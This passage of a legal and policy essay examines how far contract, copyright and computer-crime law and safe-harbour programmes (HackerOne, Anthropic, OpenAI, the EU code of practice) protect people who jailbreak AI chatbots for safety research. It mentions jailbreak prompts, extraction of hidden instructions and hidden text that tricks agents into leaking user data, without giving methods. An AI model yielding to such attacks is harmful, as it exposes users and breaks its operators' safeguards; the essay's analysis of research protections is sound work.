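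The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian adopted the recommendation in full. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that Suzy Wilson, an official at the Copyright Office, said the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research. The Register's reading of the law is persuasive, but courts do not have to follow it. The Register also had "significant reservations" about authorising research on other companies' servers without permission, partly because running a large model costs its owner money.

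A later lawsuit also shows the limits of section 1201. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's section 1201 claim against SerpApi, a company that automatically collects Google's search results, though Google may refile it, according to Techdirt's *dmca 1201*.

The Section 1201 exemption for good-faith security research should continue from October 2027 to October 2030. The Register intends to renew every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which is in doubt, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The security research exemption applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose owner or operator has authorised the work, and in 2024 the Register declined to interpret it as covering AI trustworthiness research. Petitions for new exemptions were due in August 2026. The first comments on them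 are due on December 7, opposing comments on February 22, 2027, and final replies a month later.

The table applies these rules to four kinds of conduct, assuming that a court has already struck out the contractual ban on jailbreaking.

| Conduct | Computer crime, Canada | Computer crime, US | Copyright rules on protection measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing jailbreak prompts into an open account | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply | Unlikely to apply, except perhaps to the extraction of hidden instructions |
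| Opening a new account after a ban | Could apply, especially if the person uses a false name | Could apply, especially after a written demand to stop | Unlikely to apply |
| Overloading the service with a script | Could apply, as mischief to data | Could apply if it causes damage | Unlikely to apply |
| Breaking into the developer's servers | Applies | Applies | Probably applies |

### From the judgment to the practical result

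The best result the student could reasonably hope for is that an Ontario judge would apply *Heller*, find the ban on jailbreaking unconscionable, and sever it along with the overlapping rules that prohibit the same messages.

1. **The developer loses its contract claim.** It cannot sue the student for the jailbreaks or use them to trigger the indemnity. The 200 messages were also probably lawful under the criminal and copyright rules, so the student can leave the report online with much less fear.

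2. **The original reason for closing the account fails.** The developer had cited a breach of its usage policy, and the judge has removed the rules that the student broke. Unless another valid ground existed at the time, the closure was a breach of contract.

3. **The developer chooses a new reason.** Its terms combine Anthropic's clauses with OpenAI's, so it can end the subscription for any other reason and refund the unused days. The student can argue under *Wastech* that this is retaliation, but needs evidence of the developer's motive.

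4. **The student receives a small sum.** It might be $12, or somewhat more if the judge puts a value on the lost conversations. The developer may have to pay part of the student's legal costs, but probably not all of them, and the student may have to pay a lawyer the rest. If the developer has already deleted the conversations, the judge cannot bring them back.

5. **Other people can test with less risk.** A subscriber with an open account can cite the judgment if the developer threatens to sue over a similar jailbreak. The developer can still close that account too, or write a narrower ban.

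6. **The student still cannot retest the chatbot.** By the time of the judgment, the developer may have replaced the model. To find out whether the new one gives the same advice to a fifteen-year-old, the student needs an account, and the developer can refuse to provide one.

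## Do safe harbours protect researchers better?

A developer could promise to keep the Toronto student's account open, which a ruling on unconscionability probably would not do. Such a promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects good-faith researchers from losing access. A legal safe harbour protects them from lawsuits or prosecution.

A successful *Heller* claim gives a researcher roughly the same protection as a legal safe harbour, but only after a long case and only if the researcher proves both parts of the test. A legal safe harbour applies before the testing starts, and the university laboratory could rely on it without showing that it was the weaker party. Only a technical safe harbour would have let the student retest the chatbot. That may be the more useful protection, since *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) criticised the threat of a ban,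 not of a lawsuit.

### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

HackerOne, the bug bounty company, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. According to CyberScoop, it builds on the US Justice Department's policy on security research. HackerOne's customers can choose whether to adopt it (HackerOne, 2026).

A company that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue or report people for good-faith research on its own AI systems, even if they bypass technical safeguards. It also exempts researchers from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". If somebody else sues a researcher, the company will, on request, take steps to make it known that the research was in good faith.

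The definition of good-faith research includes testing for an "unintended outcome", so it covers tests for dangerous advice even if the software has no bug. Researchers do not need a degree, an employer or advance approval. They must design their tests to avoid harm, use the results mainly to improve safety, and report them to the company. The student would probably qualify. The statement does not require researchers to keep their findings secret, although demanding payment before handing them over may disqualify someone.

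HackerOne's statement does not expressly promise to keep accounts open. Its exemption from the terms should prevent a company from closing an account for breach, but a contract like Anthropic's would still let the company end the subscription for any other reason. The statement is therefore a fairly complete legal safe harbour but a partial technical one.

It also doesn't specify who decides whether research was in good faith. For its older safe harbour for software research, HackerOne refers such disagreements to common best practices, which at least gives a researcher a standard to argue from.

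Anthropic is a HackerOne client, but HackerOne does not list the bug bounty policy that Anthropic published in May 2026 as covered by the AI safe harbour. Anthropic (2026) closed a disclosure programme to new reports the same day. HackerOne lists that programme as covered by the software safe harbour, but not the AI one.

### The developers' own promises

Anthropic's bug bounty policy includes a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action over research that follows its rules. But the programme covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code, not jailbreaks or harmful answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) likewise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models".

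Both policies nevertheless invite people to email Anthropic about jailbreaks, with enough detail to reproduce them. A student who does so gives the company evidence of a breach without any promise in return. The student could reasonably argue that by asking for working jailbreaks, Anthropic has implicitly allowed people to look for them, but the usage policy requires prior authorization.

Even for software flaws, Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether a researcher acted in good faith. Researchers need the company's written permission before telling anyone else about a flaw. Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing, but the policy sets no deadline for its reply, so a slow reply could in effect block publication.

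OpenAI's rules are spread over several programmes. On its disclosure page, OpenAI encourages responsible vulnerability research and refers readers to its bug bounty programme for details. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that, when the programme opened, its safe harbour excluded anyone who used extortion or threats. In its policy on cataloguing security flaws, OpenAI (2025) asks people not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix. It will then agree on a publication date with them. That policy does not cover jailbreaks.

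OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, aimed mainly at AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. For example, it pays for reports of hidden text that tricks an agent into leaking its user's data, if the trick works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are again out of scope, but OpenAI may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a "discrete" fix. The student's finding arguably meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because a chatbot that sometimes fails under a fictional framing may need retraining. A reward would also not exempt the student from the usage policy.

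OpenAI and Anthropic have both paid for jailbreaks from testers they chose. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned its bounty for biological risks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if accepted. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 in a similar programme for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model. Neither programme would help someone who wants to study models' advice on self-harm.

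### Programmes for vetted users

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) relaxes Claude's safeguards for security professionals who prove their identity. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for the lowest of its three tiers, and Anthropic aims to answer them within two days. Only organisations can apply for the middle tier, which allows offensive testing, or the highest, which covers critical systems such as power grids and involves a review with the US government.

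A verified user must still follow the usage policy "in full", including its ban on jailbreaking Claude. Anthropic can withdraw access in its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which apply to business customers, also allow it to discontinue a whole programme with whatever notice, if any, the programme's own terms require.

OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* is for defensive work on systems that the user owns or has permission to test. Joining can increase an organisation's legal risk. In the Japanese version of the application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, an organisation agrees to cover third-party claims that arise if someone uses its credentials in breach of the programme's terms. The usual cap on a customer's liability does not apply, so a university laboratory that joined to reduce its legal risk could owe more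 than under its ordinary contract.

OpenAI has also given safety researchers access to models before release. Its *Early Access Terms* (2024) limited the researchers to safety research and let the company end their access. OpenAI gives selected institutions more detailed answers about biology, but its usage policies still apply.

| Programme | Who qualifies | Are model safety flaws covered? | Limits on publication | Who decides |
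|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne's AI safe harbour | Anyone testing an adopter's AI system in good faith | Yes | None in the statement | Not specified |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Anyone who follows the rules, except people under US sanctions | No | Written confirmation required | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Some, mainly in agents | None in the announcement | OpenAI |
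| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Selected applicants | Yes, for biological risks | Non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Verified professionals and organisations | No, it covers work on other systems | None specific to safety findings | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Approved professionals and organisations | No, it covers work on other systems | None specific to safety findings | OpenAI |

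The student would qualify for the first row if the developer had adopted HackerOne's text, and probably for nothing else in the table.

### Proposals for flaw reports and a research addendum

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting AI flaws that borrows from software security. Researchers would follow agreed rules of engagement and fill in a standard report describing the flaw, the system and how to reproduce the flaw. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover safety flaws and give legal protection to people who follow the rules.

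The paper also proposed a coordination centre that would pass reports to everyone affected, including other developers and businesses that have built products on the model. If the student had reported to such a centre, the developer's month of silence would have mattered less, because other companies could have checked their own chatbots. But the centre could not make the original developer restore the account.

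Davidson and colleagues proposed that policymakers and research institutions press for a standard "Research Use" addendum to AI developers' terms, modelled on academic licences for software and datasets. It would expressly permit genuine research, including on sensitive topics, with "appropriate ethical oversight".

An addendum has an advantage over a separate safe harbour, because a researcher could enforce it as part of the contract. The developer could be in breach if it closed an account for research that the addendum permitted. Davidson and colleagues did not draft the addendum, so its value would depend on whether the eventual wording also limited the developer's power to close accounts for other reasons.

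The laboratory can meet the ethical oversight requirement because its ethics board had approved its study, but the student had no board. An addendum that accepted only institutional approval would exclude independent testers and journalists unless an outside body agreed to review their plans.

### Laws that protect researchers

A law can protect researchers whom developers would prefer not to authorise. In December 2025, for example, Portugal's Decree-Law 125/2025 added an exemption to its cybercrime law for people who access a system without permission in order to find and report vulnerabilities. They must do no more than necessary, seek no profit beyond their normal pay, and promptly report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre. They may not use phishing, malware or attacks that overload a service. Once the vulnerability is fixed, they have 10 days to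 delete any data they obtained.

The Portuguese exemption covers criminal liability, which is a small risk for someone typing prompts into their own account. It does not stop a company from closing that account. Like the US Justice Department's policy, it also may not cover tests of whether a model gives bad advice.

In December 2025 the United Kingdom's security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for security researchers under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. A month earlier, the government had proposed letting authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse images. Without that permission, testers who generated such images could be committing a crime. This proposal directly concerns AI safety, but it covers only one kind of harm and only testers the government has approved.

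The European Union comes closest to a technical safe harbour. Its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against them for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service or endangering the public, and must follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

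OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have all signed the code. Its promise to researchers is better than any in the companies' own bug bounties because it covers both lawsuits and account closures and sets a deadline for publication. But the developer publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators and assesses their applications, so an uninvited student gets no clear protection.

No US state appears to have passed a general safe harbour for outsiders who test AI models. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the state to give the public a way to report critical AI safety incidents, but it protects only certain employees of the large developers from retaliation. A federal proposal from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would extend protection to contractors but not to customers.

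The difference matters because an employee already has access to the evidence and risks dismissal for revealing it, whereas an outside tester like the student has to gather evidence by using the product and risks being cut off from it. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, likewise protects people who learn of wrongdoing through their work.

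Canada has no equivalent of Portugal's exemption. Bill C-8, the federal cybersecurity bill introduced in June 2025, would impose duties on operators of critical systems but would not protect outsiders who test them. Section 425.1 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence for employers to punish employees for reporting crimes to the authorities, but it does not protect customers.

### Can attackers pose as researchers?

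A criminal could jailbreak a chatbot, obtain what they wanted and then report the flaw to claim protection. A legal safe harbour handles this fairly well, because the developer can examine the person's conduct afterwards and withhold protection if they misused the result. A technical safe harbour is riskier, because the criminal might keep access to the account until that review. The developer could reduce the risk by suspending the account briefly and reviewing the case by a fixed deadline.

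Researchers could also identify themselves before they start. Anthropic's bug bounty requires testers to register with a HackerOne email address and label their requests. That works for finding a security flaw in a server, but it could spoil a test of a chatbot's behaviour, because the developer could treat labelled accounts more carefully than it would treat an ordinary fifteen-year-old. Researchers could avoid this problem by registering instead with a university or another independent body that would reveal their identity only in a dispute.

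### Who chooses the examiners?

A developer that selects its testers can favour friendly ones, or steer them towards the risks it is already working on. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) noted that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommended legal protection for auditors and good-faith researchers, provided that auditors follow established best practices. Under a condition of that kind, protection depends on a professional standard rather than on the judgement of the company being examined.

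AI developers can more easily justify choosing who tests their models when the test itself is dangerous. Few people would want OpenAI to let anyone search for jailbreaks that unlock instructions for biological weapons. The case for choosing testers is much weaker when they are checking whether a chatbot responds safely to a distressed teenager.

### Can the developer withdraw its promise?

Anthropic can change its disclosure policy at any time, but the old version still covers flaws that researchers disclosed before the change. A researcher who is midway through a study and has not yet reported anything is not clearly protected.

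In Canada, a researcher who tested a model because the developer had promised not to sue could raise promissory estoppel as a defence. Under this doctrine, which the Supreme Court of Canada set out in *Maracle v Travellers Indemnity* (1991), a person may be able to hold another party to a promise if it was meant to affect their legal relationship and the person relied on it. It would probably not help a researcher demand a new account, because Canadian courts generally treat it as a defence and not as a ground for suing.

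### Would a safe harbour make the ban easier to defend?

A developer that published a good safe harbour would have a stronger defence against a claim of unconscionability. If the contract exempted people who harm nobody and report what they find, the remaining ban on jailbreaking would mainly affect users with worse motives or careless methods, and a judge would have little reason to call it unfair. The public policy argument against the ban would also weaken, because outsiders could still look for dangerous flaws.

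That would be a good outcome, since the developer would have earned the defence by fixing the problem. But a court might give the same credit to a safe harbour that offers little protection in practice. Anthropic's bug bounty should count for very little in a dispute about jailbreaking, because it excludes jailbreaks. A private programme should also count for little if the researcher could not realistically have joined it, or would have had to stay silent about the results. The same applies to a safe harbour that the developer announced only after a student complained, because under *Heller* the court looks at the original bargain.

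A safe harbour at one company could also make a blanket ban harder to defend at another. If the first company exempts good-faith testing and its service remains safe, a judge could reasonably ask why the second cannot do the same.
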